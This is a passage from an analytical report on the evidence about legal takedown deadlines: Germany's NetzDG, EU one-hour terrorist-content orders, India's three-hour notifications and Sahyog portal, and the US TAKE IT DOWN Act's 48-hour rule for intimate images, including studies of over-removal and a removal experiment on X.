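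The evaluation did not rely on removal rates and looked instead for indirect signs of excessive deletion. The companies' rules covered the same ground as the criminal code but in broader terms. Moderators applied those rules first, and most deletions were made under them, so a post that a German court would have allowed could disappear without anyone checking whether it was legal. Speed was another possible sign. The law allowed seven days for difficult cases, so a platform that settles nearly everything on the first day may be deleting doubtful posts instead of examining them. The evaluation also considered the lack of fines for failing to delete, which would make sense if platforms were deleting more than the law required.

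The point about the companies' rules is the most persuasive, because it follows from how they said they handled complaints. The other two signs are ambiguous. Moderators may settle many complaints quickly because they are easy, and a regulator may issue no fines because it is not looking closely. It is also unclear whether the broad rules were a response to NetzDG. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter had already signed a voluntary European code on hate speech in 2016, and advertisers and campaigners in many countries wanted stricter moderation. Attributing the change to NetzDG would require evidence that moderation became stricter in Germany than elsewhere, or that the companies changed their worldwide rules because of Germany.

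### Reporting banned propaganda

Nas and Ahlert tested copyright removal by complaining about lawful texts, whereas the Counter Extremism Project, a group that campaigns against extremist content, complained about unlawful posts. Between 31 January and 14 February 2020, its Berlin office searched YouTube, Facebook and Instagram for the logos of organisations that Germany had banned, such as the "Islamic State" and the recruitment network Die Wahre Religion ("The True Religion"). Displaying such logos is a crime unless it serves purposes like education, art or journalism. The researchers left out media reports and commentary, and they cited the relevant ban order in each complaint.

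The researchers reported 92 items, and the platforms removed or blocked 40 of them, or 43.5 percent. YouTube acted on only 28 of 80, or 35 percent, and blocked some videos while leaving up others that were nearly identical. The researchers also found almost 3,000 more videos from Die Wahre Religion, with over 18 million views in total, but had no capacity to report them. Facebook blocked the two photographs they reported within hours of the report, but left up about 400 similar ones in the same profile, since platforms had to act only on reported content.

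Instagram deleted all ten profiles that the group reported, but it did so under its own rules. According to the Counter Extremism Project, this meant the companies did not have to keep the data, so prosecutors could not pursue the people behind the profiles.

YouTube told the group in April that it had blocked every video on the list. This may reflect action by a public authority, after private complaints had failed, rather than YouTube correcting its own mistakes. In March, most of the Die Wahre Religion videos already carried a note saying that YouTube had blocked them because of an official notice or order.

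The Counter Extremism Project has an interest in this result, because it argues for automatic filters and helped to develop one. It also chose the videos by hand, so 35 percent is not an estimate for illegal posts in general. But the test was easy for YouTube, with recognisable logos, published bans and the relevant order attached, and YouTube still left most of the videos online. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the law frightened platforms into deleting whatever people reported. One reason may be that a single wrong decision cost a platform nothing under NetzDG, unlike in the invented example of the doubtful video.

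### The comments that disappeared

Critics of NetzDG most often cite a finding from *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University in the United States. The paper reported that 99.7 percent of deleted comments on German Facebook pages and 98.9 percent on German YouTube channels were legal.

The researchers chose the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels of national media and politicians in Germany, France and Sweden, ten of each per country. The German ones included *Der Spiegel*, *Bild* and Alice Weidel of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). For two weeks in the summer of 2023, software collected all the comments on recent posts every eight to ten minutes and recorded which earlier ones were missing. It collected 1,276,731 comments, of which 43,497 disappeared. Lawyers specialising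 in each country's law then assessed random samples of 1,000 deleted comments per platform in Germany and France, and all of the roughly 800 per platform in Sweden.

In the German samples, the study classified more than 80 percent of the deleted comments as general expressions of opinion, with no attack on anyone. One commenter wrote that the climate crisis was a fantasy. The lawyers could see the post or video a comment appeared under but not the comment it replied to, so they may have misjudged some. A few such errors would not change the finding that very few of the comments deleted from these pages were criminal.

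It is unclear whether the law caused the comments to disappear. The platform, the politician or newspaper running the page, or the commenter could have deleted them, and The Future of Free Speech states that the software could not tell which. Newspapers also have reasons unrelated to the law to delete comments, and none of the ten German YouTube channels published any rules on how it did so.

The comparison between countries does not support the claim consistently either. NetzDG applied to Facebook and YouTube in Germany, and to neither in France or Sweden. If fear of fines was behind the deletions, the German rates should be higher on both platforms. Multiplying the share of comments that disappeared by the share of those that were legal gives the proportion of all comments that were lawful and vanished:

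| Pages studied | Comments that disappeared | Share of these that were legal | Legal comments lost, as a share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% | 0.58% |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% | 1.10% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% | 0.44% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% | 11.3% |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% | 6.3% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% | 3.9% |

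Germany lost more lawful comments than the other countries on YouTube, but France lost nearly twice as many as Germany on Facebook. Part of the difference may come from events in France, where police killed a 17-year-old, Nahel Merzouk, during the fortnight studied there, and the riots that followed filled the comment sections with anger. The Swedish channels were also smaller and more partisan, because several large Swedish media companies had closed their YouTube comments. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, 6.2 percent of comments on five Danish media pages on Facebook disappeared, and only 1.1 percent of those were illegal, although Denmark had no such law. The vast majority of deleted comments seem to be legal wherever somebody moderates a comment section.

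Mchangama, who directs the think tank, drew a stronger conclusion in *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden* (2024). He wrote that the German figures suggest platforms are "excessively cautious", possibly because of the fines. To link the deletions to the platforms, he pointed out that Meta, Facebook's owner, finds nearly 95 percent of the hate speech it acts on before any user reports it. This is weak evidence that the platforms made the deletions, because the figure leaves out comments that page owners and authors delete. It also weakens the connection to NetzDG, whose deadlines began only when someone complained. Companies could still have deleted posts early to avoid complaints, but showing that would need separate evidence.

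The think tank also suggested that over-removal may be a bigger problem than under-removal. But its lawyers did not examine any of the 1.2 million comments that stayed up, so the study did not measure under-removal. The software also followed each post for only 48 hours and would have missed many removals of harder cases, which platforms had a week to decide. The argument nevertheless continues in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?*, a paper from the same think tank, in which Alkiviadou (2025) blames tight deadlines, vague law and reliance on artificial intelligence for the removal of lawful speech under NetzDG and the Digital Services Act.

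### Did hatred decline?

Economists' studies of the law's benefits are better designed than any study of its drawbacks. Two teams scored tweets with Perspective, a Google program that rates from 0 to 1 how likely readers are to find a text toxic, insulting or threatening. Its scores do not measure whether a text is illegal.

Andres and Slivko compared Germany with Austria, where people tweet in the same language but NetzDG did not apply. They drew random followers of the AfD and its Austrian counterpart, the Freedom Party (FPÖ), for a final sample of 1,337 accounts. They collected about 160,000 of these users' tweets on migration and religion, from 18 months before the law took effect to 18 months after. Their difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in Austria from the change in Germany, which removes any trend common to both.

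Most scores fell by about 0.02 in Germany relative to the comparison group, and the score for attacks on people's identity fell by 0.03 from an average of 0.57. The number of hateful tweets fell by around 10 percent, with a margin of error from almost no change to a drop of about 20 percent. Identity attacks fell by roughly one per user each month, from nine. An analysis that assumed the law had started a year earlier showed no effect, as expected if the law caused the drop.

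Austria was an imperfect comparison. In the raw averages, identity attacks fell from 0.60 to 0.57 in Germany but rose from 0.53 to 0.59 in the Austrian comparison group, so the rise in Austria contributed more to the gap than the fall in Germany. The Freedom Party had entered Austria's government in December 2017, two weeks before NetzDG's duties took effect, and this may have changed how its followers talked about migration. The drop in severe toxicity is more convincing, because the average fell from 0.33 to 0.29 in Germany and stayed at 0.28 in the comparison group.

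Unexpectedly, scores improved mostly among moderately hostile tweets. The most hateful tweets hardly declined, and threats showed no clear change. The researchers concluded that users had probably softened their language and that deletion of the worst posts had mattered less. That may be a gain for refugees who read Twitter, but moderately hostile tweets are mostly lawful, so self-censorship would produce the same pattern. The researchers could see only tweets that still existed in May 2020, so they could not check what Twitter had deleted. They found no effect on tweets about other subjects, which is evidence against indiscriminate deletion but not against the loss of lawful posts about migration.

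In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) collected every surviving tweet containing the word "refugee" and compared users within Germany who were likely to be affected by the law with other users there. Toxicity dropped by 19 percent among the quarter of users who had been most toxic before the law, and by about 5 percent among followers of the AfD.

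The smaller number is probably more accurate. People who score in the top quarter on any noisy measure tend to score closer to average the next time, even if nothing has happened to them. Selecting users for their past toxicity can therefore exaggerate the fall, while selecting them for following a party mostly avoids this problem. The same study found that the platforms covered by the law gained about 8 percent more users than would otherwise be expected, so stricter moderation does not seem to have driven people away. It also found no sign that users talked more about censorship.

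The researchers then used a non-profit organisation's record of 10,080 attacks and other incidents against refugees to compare towns by how many AfD Facebook followers they had per head before the law. Where that number was higher by one standard deviation, a common measure of variation, there were 1 percent fewer incidents after the law than there otherwise would have been. The fall was about twice as large for incidents with several perpetrators. Attitudes towards refugees did not improve in survey data, and Jiménez Durán and colleagues infer that the law made it harder for attackers to find one another and organise.

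A separate calculation covered all hate crimes in Germany. It compared the country with an artificial Germany without NetzDG, built from the records of 21 other countries and weighted to match the real one in the years before the law. After the law, the real Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than the artificial one. This estimate is less reliable than the one from comparing towns, because few countries had experienced a refugee influx like Germany's, and attacks in Germany had peaked in early 2016, well before the law. The comparison between towns handles that decline better, since towns with many and few AfD followers had followed similar trends up to 2017. It also yields a much smaller effect.

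Jiménez Durán and colleagues do not claim to show that the law was worthwhile overall, because they could not measure lost freedom of speech. Two of them, Müller and Schwarz, argue in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (2025) that moderation should follow existing law so as not to add new limits on speech. They also acknowledge that deleting posts may distort online debate, and suggest that language models could soften hateful wording instead. Many users might resent having their posts reworded more than having them deleted.

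### How far each claim holds

NetzDG's complaint procedure removed too few posts to change the tone of German Twitter or disrupt the planning of attacks by itself. If the law had those effects, it must have worked mostly by making platforms stricter in general or users more careful, which very likely suppressed some lawful posts too. Without that wider influence, the law can hardly have caused mass over-removal either. Supporters who credit it with fewer hate crimes and critics who blame it for widespread suppression of lawful speech therefore both rely on this wider influence, and each group should take the other's claim seriously.

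Platforms rejected more than four in five complaints in most of the periods described here, and YouTube rejected many that were well founded. This contradicts the critics' simplest claim, that platforms facing a 24-hour deadline delete whatever users report. Their broader claim, that the law pushed companies into stricter rules for everyone, is plausible but unproven. Nobody has measured how many lawful posts platforms removed in Germany before and after 2018, or compared the change with that in another country.

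A small decline in hostile language among far-right Twitter users is reasonably well established, because two teams found it using different comparison groups. The evidence for a reduction in violence is weaker because it comes from only one team. None of these studies isolates the effect of the 24-hour deadline, which was introduced together with the complaint forms, reporting duties and threat of fines, so a law with the same fines and a one-week limit might have worked as well.

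The repeal of NetzDG offers another chance to test the law's effects. The Future of Free Speech proposed repeating its count of deleted comments now that one European law covers the three countries it studied. The new study would still need to determine who deleted each comment, but the Digital Services Act makes that easier by requiring large platforms to record the reasons for their own removals in a public database.

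## Government removal orders with deadlines of one to three hours: the EU and India

The EU's rules on terrorist content and India's rules on unlawful content let officials decide what must be removed, whereas Germany left platforms to judge complaints. This makes the EU and Indian rules the closest precedents for a regulator's order to an AI company. Review by an official should filter out the baseless complaints that lead platforms to delete lawful material. But if the official is wrong, nobody can correct the mistake before the post is removed.

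### One hour in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) has applied since June 2022. Each member state chooses which authorities may issue removal orders, and most have chosen police or intelligence agencies, according to the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026). The agency interviewed 62 officials, platform employees and outside experts for the study. German police need no judge's approval for an order, according to heise online's *Combating terrorism* (2025). Before the regulation, member states typically had terrorist material removed during criminal proceedings that involved a judge or prosecutor.

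The regulation defines terrorist content as material that incites terrorist attacks, recruits for a terrorist group, threatens an attack or teaches people how to make weapons for one. Glorifying past attacks counts as incitement if it creates a danger of new ones. The definition excludes radical opinions in political debate and material published for education, journalism, art or research. Anyone applying it therefore has to determine why someone posted a video as well as what it shows.

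An authority must explain the procedure to a platform at least 12 hours before sending it a first order, except in an emergency such as an attack in progress. The hour starts when the platform receives the order. If the order contains an obvious error, or a technical fault prevents the platform from complying, the hour starts only once the authority has clarified the order or the fault is over. A platform that disagrees with the order must still remove the post or block it throughout the EU within the hour, and can object afterwards.

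The platform then keeps a copy of the post for six months, as evidence for investigators and so that it can restore the post after a successful appeal. It must tell the user about the removal and explain the reasons on request. The authority can forbid this for up to six weeks, and then for another six, if secrecy is necessary for public security. If the order came from another country, the user has 48 hours after learning the reasons to ask the platform's home country to review it. That review must finish within 72 hours, so a wrongly removed post could in theory be back online about five days after the user learned the reasons.

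### Few orders, mostly obeyed

Spain issued the first two orders on 24 April 2023. One concerned a document on the messaging service Telegram that glorified right-wing attacks, and the other an Islamic State combat video on the Internet Archive, a digital library. Both companies complied within the hour. Neither had its main office or a legal representative in the EU at the time, so Spain had no home-country authority to send copies of the orders to for review.

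By the end of 2023, six countries had issued at least 349 removal orders to 13 platforms, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). Germany issued 249 of them, all after Hamas attacked Israel that October and most to Telegram. The Commission counted ten late removals, all by the same platform. Spain complained to the Commission about Meta, which accepted orders only through a web form. The form gave Spain no way to send the advance explanation or to copy an order to the country responsible for reviewing it.

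Authorities have since issued many more orders, with over 3,400 sent between July 2023 and October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026), which summarises the Commission's latest evaluation. As of April 2025, 92 percent of orders had led to removal, but this figure does not show how many removals took longer than an hour. Some of the orders that failed probably went to companies outside the EU that have never appointed a legal representative there. Officials told FRA that such companies are less likely to respond and that authorities have less reason to send them orders at all.

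German police issued 482 removal orders in 2024 and 245 in 2025. Platforms failed to carry out only 0.8 percent of the 2025 orders, or about two, according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026). Of the 245 orders, 203 went to companies outside Germany. The Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator that can fine companies for disobeying, did not need to open any cases that year. Its *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) attributes the fall in orders to platforms removing more posts after informal requests, which the police usually send first.

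Officials do not always treat the one-hour deadline as urgent. Some told FRA that they accept a delay of up to a day. Outside experts described authorities that collect material for a while and then send a batch of orders at once, each with a one-hour limit. Interviewees in every group accepted the need for speed with footage like that of the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the gunman streamed live and has inspired other attackers. But the regulation sets the same deadline for an old propaganda document that has been on a file-sharing site for months.

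The one-hour deadline is also harder for small companies to meet than for large ones. A Commission-funded project surveyed 48 European hosting companies and found that small ones knew little about the regulation and often had nobody on duty at night. An employee of one platform told FRA that "everything under 24 hours is very unlikely to be handled by startups". Several large platforms said they try to assess a post before removing it but usually run out of time, while others remove first and review later. A smaller company that fears a fine has even less reason to question an order.

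### Requests backed by the threat of an order

German police first send informal requests, called *referrals*, for a platform to check a post against its own rules and decide whether to remove it. Authorities sent almost 190,000 referrals in the same period as they issued 3,400 orders, or about 56 for every order. Many officials prefer referrals because they need no formal statement of reasons and can cover anything that breaks a platform's rules, not only terrorist content.

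None of the regulation's safeguards apply to referrals. The authority doesn't have to justify its request, no other country reviews it, and the user has only the platform's ordinary complaints procedure. Officials and outside experts told FRA that platforms have responded to referrals more readily since the regulation took effect, because they know that an order can follow. Two final orders within a year can also lead the authority to classify a platform as "exposed to terrorist content", and the platform must then take further protective measures and report on them. One expert said that compliance with referrals is voluntary only "in a certain sense", given the threat of enforcement.

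If the regulation causes over-removal, most of it probably happens through referrals. Similarly, the strongest argument against Germany's NetzDG concerned deletions under the platforms' own rules. Member states must publish the number of their orders but not of their referrals, which limits what anyone can learn from the official figures.

About 84 percent of the removal orders sent through Europol, the EU's police agency, up to March 2025 concerned jihadist content, and about 13 percent concerned right-wing extremism. Officials told FRA that this is because they rely on lists of banned organisations, which consist mostly of jihadist groups, and because right-wing extremists often communicate through jokes and memes whose meaning is harder to prove. The imbalance does not mean that individual orders were wrong. But several interviewees said that orders increased after October 2023 and mainly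 hit pro-Palestinian posts, and officials admitted that Arabic text is difficult to judge out of context. Mistakes are most likely in that material, and they mostly affect Muslims and Arabic speakers.

### Why no order has been reversed

By the end of 2023, no platform had challenged an order in court and no authority had reviewed another country's order. FRA looked for court cases in every member state up to the end of 2024 and found none. Some authorities had begun to review foreign orders by the time of FRA's interviews, but they had not overturned any.

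Officials say nobody has grounds to complain because they issue orders only against clear terrorist propaganda. This is plausible for much of the material, such as videos with an Islamic State logo, but the checks that should catch exceptions are weak. One official responsible for reviewing foreign orders told FRA, "I don't always open the file to see the content", and attributed this to trust between European states. Others assumed they had to act only if somebody asked. Several platforms said they trust the authorities' judgement, so each side may be relying on the other to find mistakes.

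Users may not know that an authority ordered the removal of their post, because some platforms either do not tell them or put a vague label in the post's place. Most interviewees said that authorities seldom forbid platforms to inform the user, but some said they do so regularly. A user who wants to challenge the order in court must do so in the country that issued it, which may be neither the user's nor the platform's. By the time a court decides, a post about a current event such as a protest has lost most of its value.

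German figures on a related procedure suggest that an absence of reversals proves little. Platforms classified as exposed to terrorist content must also look for ways to keep it off their services themselves. The regulation requires them to offer a complaints procedure for removals they make on their own, but not for removals that an authority ordered. In 2025, German platforms removed 10,562 items on their own and received 42 complaints. They restored seven items, or one for every six complaints. At the same rates, the 482 orders that German police issued in 2024 would have led to about two complaints and probably no reversals. Official orders may well be more accurate than the platforms' own removals, but several hundred orders without a reversal would be expected either way.

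### The French courts and the one-hour deadline

France tried to introduce a one-hour deadline before the EU did. Its parliament passed the Avia law in May 2020, requiring websites to remove terrorist content or images of child sexual abuse within an hour of a government notice. A single failure could bring a year in prison and a fine of €250,000. The law also gave large platforms 24 hours after any user's complaint to remove manifestly unlawful hate speech and certain sexual material, with the same maximum fine.

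The Constitutional Council struck down both provisions on 18 June 2020, before they took effect. It held that they restricted free expression in a way that was not necessary, appropriate and proportionate, as FRA notes. It objected that the one-hour rule let the administration alone decide what was unlawful. An appeal would not have suspended the notice, and an hour was too short to get a judge's decision, so a website would have had to obey or risk punishment before any court reviewed the material.

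The Constitutional Council objected to the 24-hour rule because it made platforms decide questions that belonged to a court. Users could report any number of posts, and judging some of them required considering the context and technical points of criminal law. Platforms could be fined for each failure, and the law gave them no clear defence. The law had never operated, so the Council reasoned from these incentives and concluded that platforms would tend to delete whatever users reported, lawful or not. Platforms rejected most complaints in the German figures, which suggests that the prediction was too strong. However, unlike the German fines, the French ones would have applied to individual decisions.

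Two years later, France adopted a law to apply the EU regulation, again with a one-hour limit, and the Constitutional Council approved it. This version had more safeguards. Orders had to include reasons, an independent official at the media regulator could challenge a doubtful order in court, and courts had to rule on challenges within 72 hours.

Six organisations, including the digital-rights groups La Quadrature du Net and European Digital Rights (EDRi), then challenged the decree that put the system into practice. EDRi's *French Administrative Supreme Court illegitimately buries the debate over internet censorship law* (2025) explains that their real target was the regulation itself, which only the EU's Court of Justice can annul. They asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to refer the question to the EU court. The Conseil d'État refused and dismissed their case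 on 16 June 2025.

The Conseil d'État accepted that a one-hour deadline makes it impossible in practice to have a court suspend an order in time. But it found that this did not by itself restrict expression disproportionately, because platforms and users can challenge the order afterwards, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a body that tracks European media law. The court also said that the authority issuing the orders need not be independent of the government, and that EU law does not always require a decision to be suspended during an appeal, according to excerpts published by FRA.

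But this reasoning relies on remedies that nobody had used by the end of 2024. In cases about other restrictions on speech, the European Court of Human Rights has warned that court review may not prevent abuse if it happens only afterwards and only on request. Neither that court nor the EU's Court of Justice took part in the French case, so the ruling settles the matter only for France.

### India's three-hour rule

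India turned to government orders because private notices had worked badly. In 2011 Rishabh Dara of the Centre for Internet and Society, a research group in Bangalore, tested new rules that gave online companies 36 hours to act on a complaint from anyone. He sent deliberately flawed notices to seven companies, and six removed more than the law required. The sample was tiny, but the result matches the Dutch test with the Multatuli text.

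In 2015 the Indian Supreme Court ruled in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* that companies need to remove content only after a court order or a government notification. A platform that ignores such an order or notification risks losing its safe harbour. The ruling protected speakers from malicious private complainants but left officials as the main source of fast removals.

On 20 February 2026 the government cut the deadline for such notifications from 36 hours to three. A platform now has two hours, instead of 24, to act when a person complains about an intimate or impersonating image of themselves. These complaints are takedown notices like those under the US intimate-image law, but with a far shorter deadline. The amended rules also cover "synthetically generated information", meaning sound, pictures or video that a computer has created or altered so that they could pass for a real person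 or event. Routine editing such as colour correction does not count.

The Indian government argues that a convincing forgery does most of its damage within hours and that large platforms have the technology to act quickly. Deepfakes made this argument more pressing. A fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused an outcry in November 2023, and in January 2026 the government directed X to deal with sexualised images from its chatbot, Grok. A 36-hour limit is too slow for a forged video released on the eve of an election or a riot. But the three-hour limit applies to all unlawful content, including an allegedly defamatory post that has been online for years.

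### Sahyog and the case that X lost

India has two routes for removing material. Under Section 69A of its Information Technology Act, the central government can block content on a few grounds, such as national security and public order. A committee must examine each request, and the government must record its reasons in writing. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 2015 partly because of these safeguards. The other route is to notify a platform, which risks losing its safe harbour if it doesn't remove the material. This route covers many more kinds of content, and state governments and the police can use it too.

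In October 2024 the Home Ministry opened an online portal called Sahyog ("cooperation"), through which central and state agencies send such notifications to platforms. X refused to join and sued in the Karnataka High Court in March 2025. It argued that the safe-harbour provision only describes when a platform loses its protection and gives no official the power to order removals. X said Sahyog therefore let thousands of officials censor posts without the safeguards of Section 69A.

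Citing court filings, Reuters reported in 2025 that Indian agencies had told X to remove about 1,400 posts or accounts between March 2024 and June 2025. Many orders concerned false or inflammatory material. But the railways ministry also wanted X to remove posts, including news reports, about a stampede at New Delhi station that killed 18 people, and police in Chennai objected to a cartoon that depicted inflation as a red dinosaur. X chose these examples to win a lawsuit, so they do not show what share of the orders was improper, but they do show that officials used a power meant for unlawful content against journalism and satire. No comparable set of files on the EU's orders has become public, so few people could have found out whether those orders were used the same way.

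Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed X's case on 24 September 2025. He held that social media needs regulation, particularly to protect women, and that Sahyog serves the public good. He also held that X, as a foreign company, could not invoke the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to citizens. This matters beyond India because users seldom learn enough to challenge an order themselves, so if the platform cannot assert their rights, often nobody will. X appealed to a larger bench of the same court.

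### Reasons, secrecy and review

A month after the ruling, the government restricted the power to issue notifications to senior officials. In the police, only specially authorised officers of at least the rank of deputy inspector general may now issue them. The change addresses part of X's complaint and brings India's written rules closer to the European system, although important differences remain.

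| | EU terrorist-content orders | India's three-hour notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Terrorist content only | Any unlawful content, including defamation and threats to public order |
| Reasons | Detailed statement and exact web address | Legal basis, the unlawful act and the exact web address |
| Telling the user | Required, unless the authority forbids it for up to 12 weeks | No duty to tell the user about a government notification |
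| Review without a court | Authority in the platform's home country, within 72 hours of a request | Senior official of the same government, once a month |
| If the order was wrong | Order lapses and the platform must restore the post at once | No fixed procedure for restoring the post |

The accuracy of removal orders probably depends most on what content they cover. A police officer can often recognise an Islamic State video within minutes, but defamation depends on whether a statement is true, and no official can reliably determine that about a stranger's post. Indian officials also have a stronger conflict of interest. The railways ministry asked for the removal of reports about its own station, while a European police force that orders the removal of jihadist propaganda is not protecting its own reputation.

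Reversing a removal could also take longer in India, where reviews are monthly. A wrongly removed news report might wait weeks before a second official considers it, and that official works for the government that ordered the removal. The European procedure could take days, but it has not yet restored any posts. India's broader power and weaker review make over-removal more likely there, but the figures published by the EU and India are not enough to calculate either's error rate.

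The European Commission (2026) said in February that it would consider revising the regulation based on its evaluation. FRA's findings suggest involving an independent body before an authority issues an order and publishing data on referrals, neither of which would require a longer deadline. An independent check would delay urgent orders, but officials who collect posts for days before sending them in a batch have time for one.

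## The US 48-hour rule for intimate images and deepfakes

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent. It also gives platforms 48 hours to remove them once the person shown asks, without requiring a government order. The criminal ban took effect when President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025, but platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty. There is good evidence that at least one large platform ignored victims before the Act, but far less evidence about what platforms have removed since the duty took effect.

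### Which images the Act covers

The removal duty applies to an "intimate visual depiction" published without the consent of the person shown, who must be identifiable by their face or by something like a birthmark. Congress took the definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law that lets victims sue people who share such pictures. It covers naked genitals, women's bare nipples and sexually explicit conduct, but not nudity that the person chose to display in a public place, such as at a topless protest. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini generally falls outside the definition. So would most pictures of people in bunny suits, the costume in the title of *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of AI-made sexual images on X.

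An AI-made or edited image counts as a "digital forgery" if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic one, so cartoons and obvious fakes do not count. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces the removal duty, tells businesses that the duty covers both real and fake images. The section on removal does not mention forgeries, but the Act defines them as a kind of intimate depiction.

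A prosecutor has to prove much more than a person requesting removal has to state:

| Condition | Criminal ban (images of adults) | Removal duty |
|---|---|---|
| No consent | Required for forgeries; for real images, the person must have had a reasonable expectation of privacy | Required, and the requester states it |
| Not voluntarily exposed in public or commercially | Required | Leaves out voluntary public nudity, but not commercial images |
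| Not a matter of public concern | Required | No such limit |
| Harm, or intent to harm | Required | No such limit |
| Exceptions for medical, educational and legal uses | Yes | None |
| Who decides | A court | The platform |

Someone who posts a photograph of guards abusing naked prisoners whose faces are visible has probably committed no crime, because the picture is a matter of public concern. But if one of the prisoners asks the platform to remove it, the Act has no exception for newsworthy pictures that would let the platform refuse. The Act does not require a newspaper to remove the same photograph from its own website, because it excludes sites that consist mainly of content their owners have selected.

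### What a platform must do in 48 hours

A request should include any information that would help the platform check that the image was published without consent, in addition to the signature, contact details, location of the image and good-faith statement. The requester need not prove who they are or swear to anything, and the Act's removal section has no equivalent of copyright law's penalties for perjury and knowing misrepresentation.

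The platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours, weekends included. Congress made no exception for small sites and extended the FTC's authority to non-profits, so a volunteer-run forum has the same deadline as Facebook.

The Act requires platforms to make "reasonable efforts" to remove "known identical copies", but the FTC's guidance is stricter. It tells platforms that they "must find and remove duplicate photos or videos", according to the law firm Covington & Burling's blog Inside Privacy (2026). The agency also recommends digital fingerprinting (*hashing*) and sharing the fingerprints with organisations that help other sites block the same picture. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows what efforts would be reasonable. An abuser can often defeat the matching by cropping or editing the picture, and the duty to search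 does not cover altered copies.

A platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. The Act gives victims no new right to sue, so they cannot enforce the duty themselves, according to Wilson Sonsini's *The Take It Down Act Goes Up to President Trump's Desk* (2025). The Act sets no fine for removing too much and, like copyright law, shields good-faith removals from lawsuits.

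The strength of this pressure to remove images depends on how often the FTC acts. If a wrongful removal cost a platform $5 in goodwill and every failure to remove brought the maximum fine, the platform would keep an image up only if it were more than 99.99 percent sure the request was baseless. If only one failure in a thousand brought the fine, about 91 percent would be enough. The Act also penalises only a failure to "reasonably comply", which gives a platform some room to refuse a request after checking it properly.

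### AI services that make the image

The Act covers public websites and apps that either primarily provide a forum for users' content or, as a regular part of their business, publish, host or make available non-consensual intimate images. A general-purpose chatbot that shows a picture only to the user who asked for it fits neither description well. The takedown duty also applies to images "published on" a platform, and a picture in a private chat arguably is not published.

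The FTC has taken a broader view of "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude. On 20 May 2026 it warned 12 companies that offer them. In its letter, the FTC states that it has "reason to believe" the recipient is a covered platform and faults it for having no removal process. It adds that this is not a formal determination, so whether these companies are covered remains an open question until the FTC brings a case and a court rules on it.

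Even if the FTC is right, a nudify service could comply by adding a removal form and keep making fake nude images of people on request. The Act requires platforms to remove existing images but does not require anyone to stop making them. Minnesota has tried to stop their creation with a law against the technology itself. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to block that law in July 2026. Masnick (2026), the editor of Techdirt, dislikes the apps but considers the Minnesota law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

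If a company owns both an image generator and a social network, the Act may cover only the network. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, conclude that the Act appears to apply service by service, though they are unsure how broadly the FTC will define a service. A victim can ask X to remove a fake nude that Grok made and somebody posted there, but the separate Grok app may have no duty to act on the same picture.

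### Fifty fake nudes on X

One in eight US adults has had intimate images shared without consent or been threatened with it. By 2024, 48 states had laws on the subject, but these mostly punished perpetrators and did little to get images removed. Some victims turned to copyright law instead, which helps only those who own the copyright, usually because they took the picture themselves. A copyright complaint may also give an abuser the victim's home address, since X forwards the whole complaint to the person who posted the image.

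In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the copyright route with X's own procedure. They used AI to make nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and checked with face-recognition software that none resembled a real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, making 50 posts. After 10 to 12 days, they reported 25 of the posts through X's form for non-consensual nudity, and a week later they reported the other 25 through its copyright form. Each report came from an account in the name of the woman shown. The two messages were nearly the same, but in the first the sender said the photo showed her, and in the second she said she owned the copyright. The copyright message also included the legal statements that such a notice requires, because X had asked for more information when a trial message was too short.

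X removed all 25 pictures reported under copyright law within 25 hours. The fastest removal took about 13 hours and the average was 20.3 hours. In three weeks it removed none of the 25 pictures reported as intimate images, although its rules banned them and called for the permanent suspension of anyone who posted them. It temporarily suspended the five accounts reported for copyright infringement and took no action against the five reported for intimate images.

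X dealt with all the copyright reports about each woman within minutes of each other, so it may have made only about five separate decisions. Even so, a result this one-sided would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The researchers tested only one platform and used only pictures of young white women. They posted the pictures from new accounts with almost no audience, and each post got about eight views. X might react differently to a picture that thousands of people have seen.

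Copyright law has no deadline in hours, yet X removed the pictures in about half the time that the new Act allows. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a legal duty to remove than for a 48-hour deadline. Li told the University of Michigan's news service that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't" (Hindi 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*). She also warned that mandatory fast removal could cause "collateral damage". Her experiment illustrates the risk, because X accepted all 25 copyright claims even though they were false, with fictional claimants and random street addresses.

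Li and colleagues also cite research that online content peaks within about 30 hours. A platform that takes the full 48 hours may therefore remove a post after most of its audience has seen it. An intimate picture can still do damage years later if an employer or new partner finds it, so late removal is worth much more here than for breaking news.

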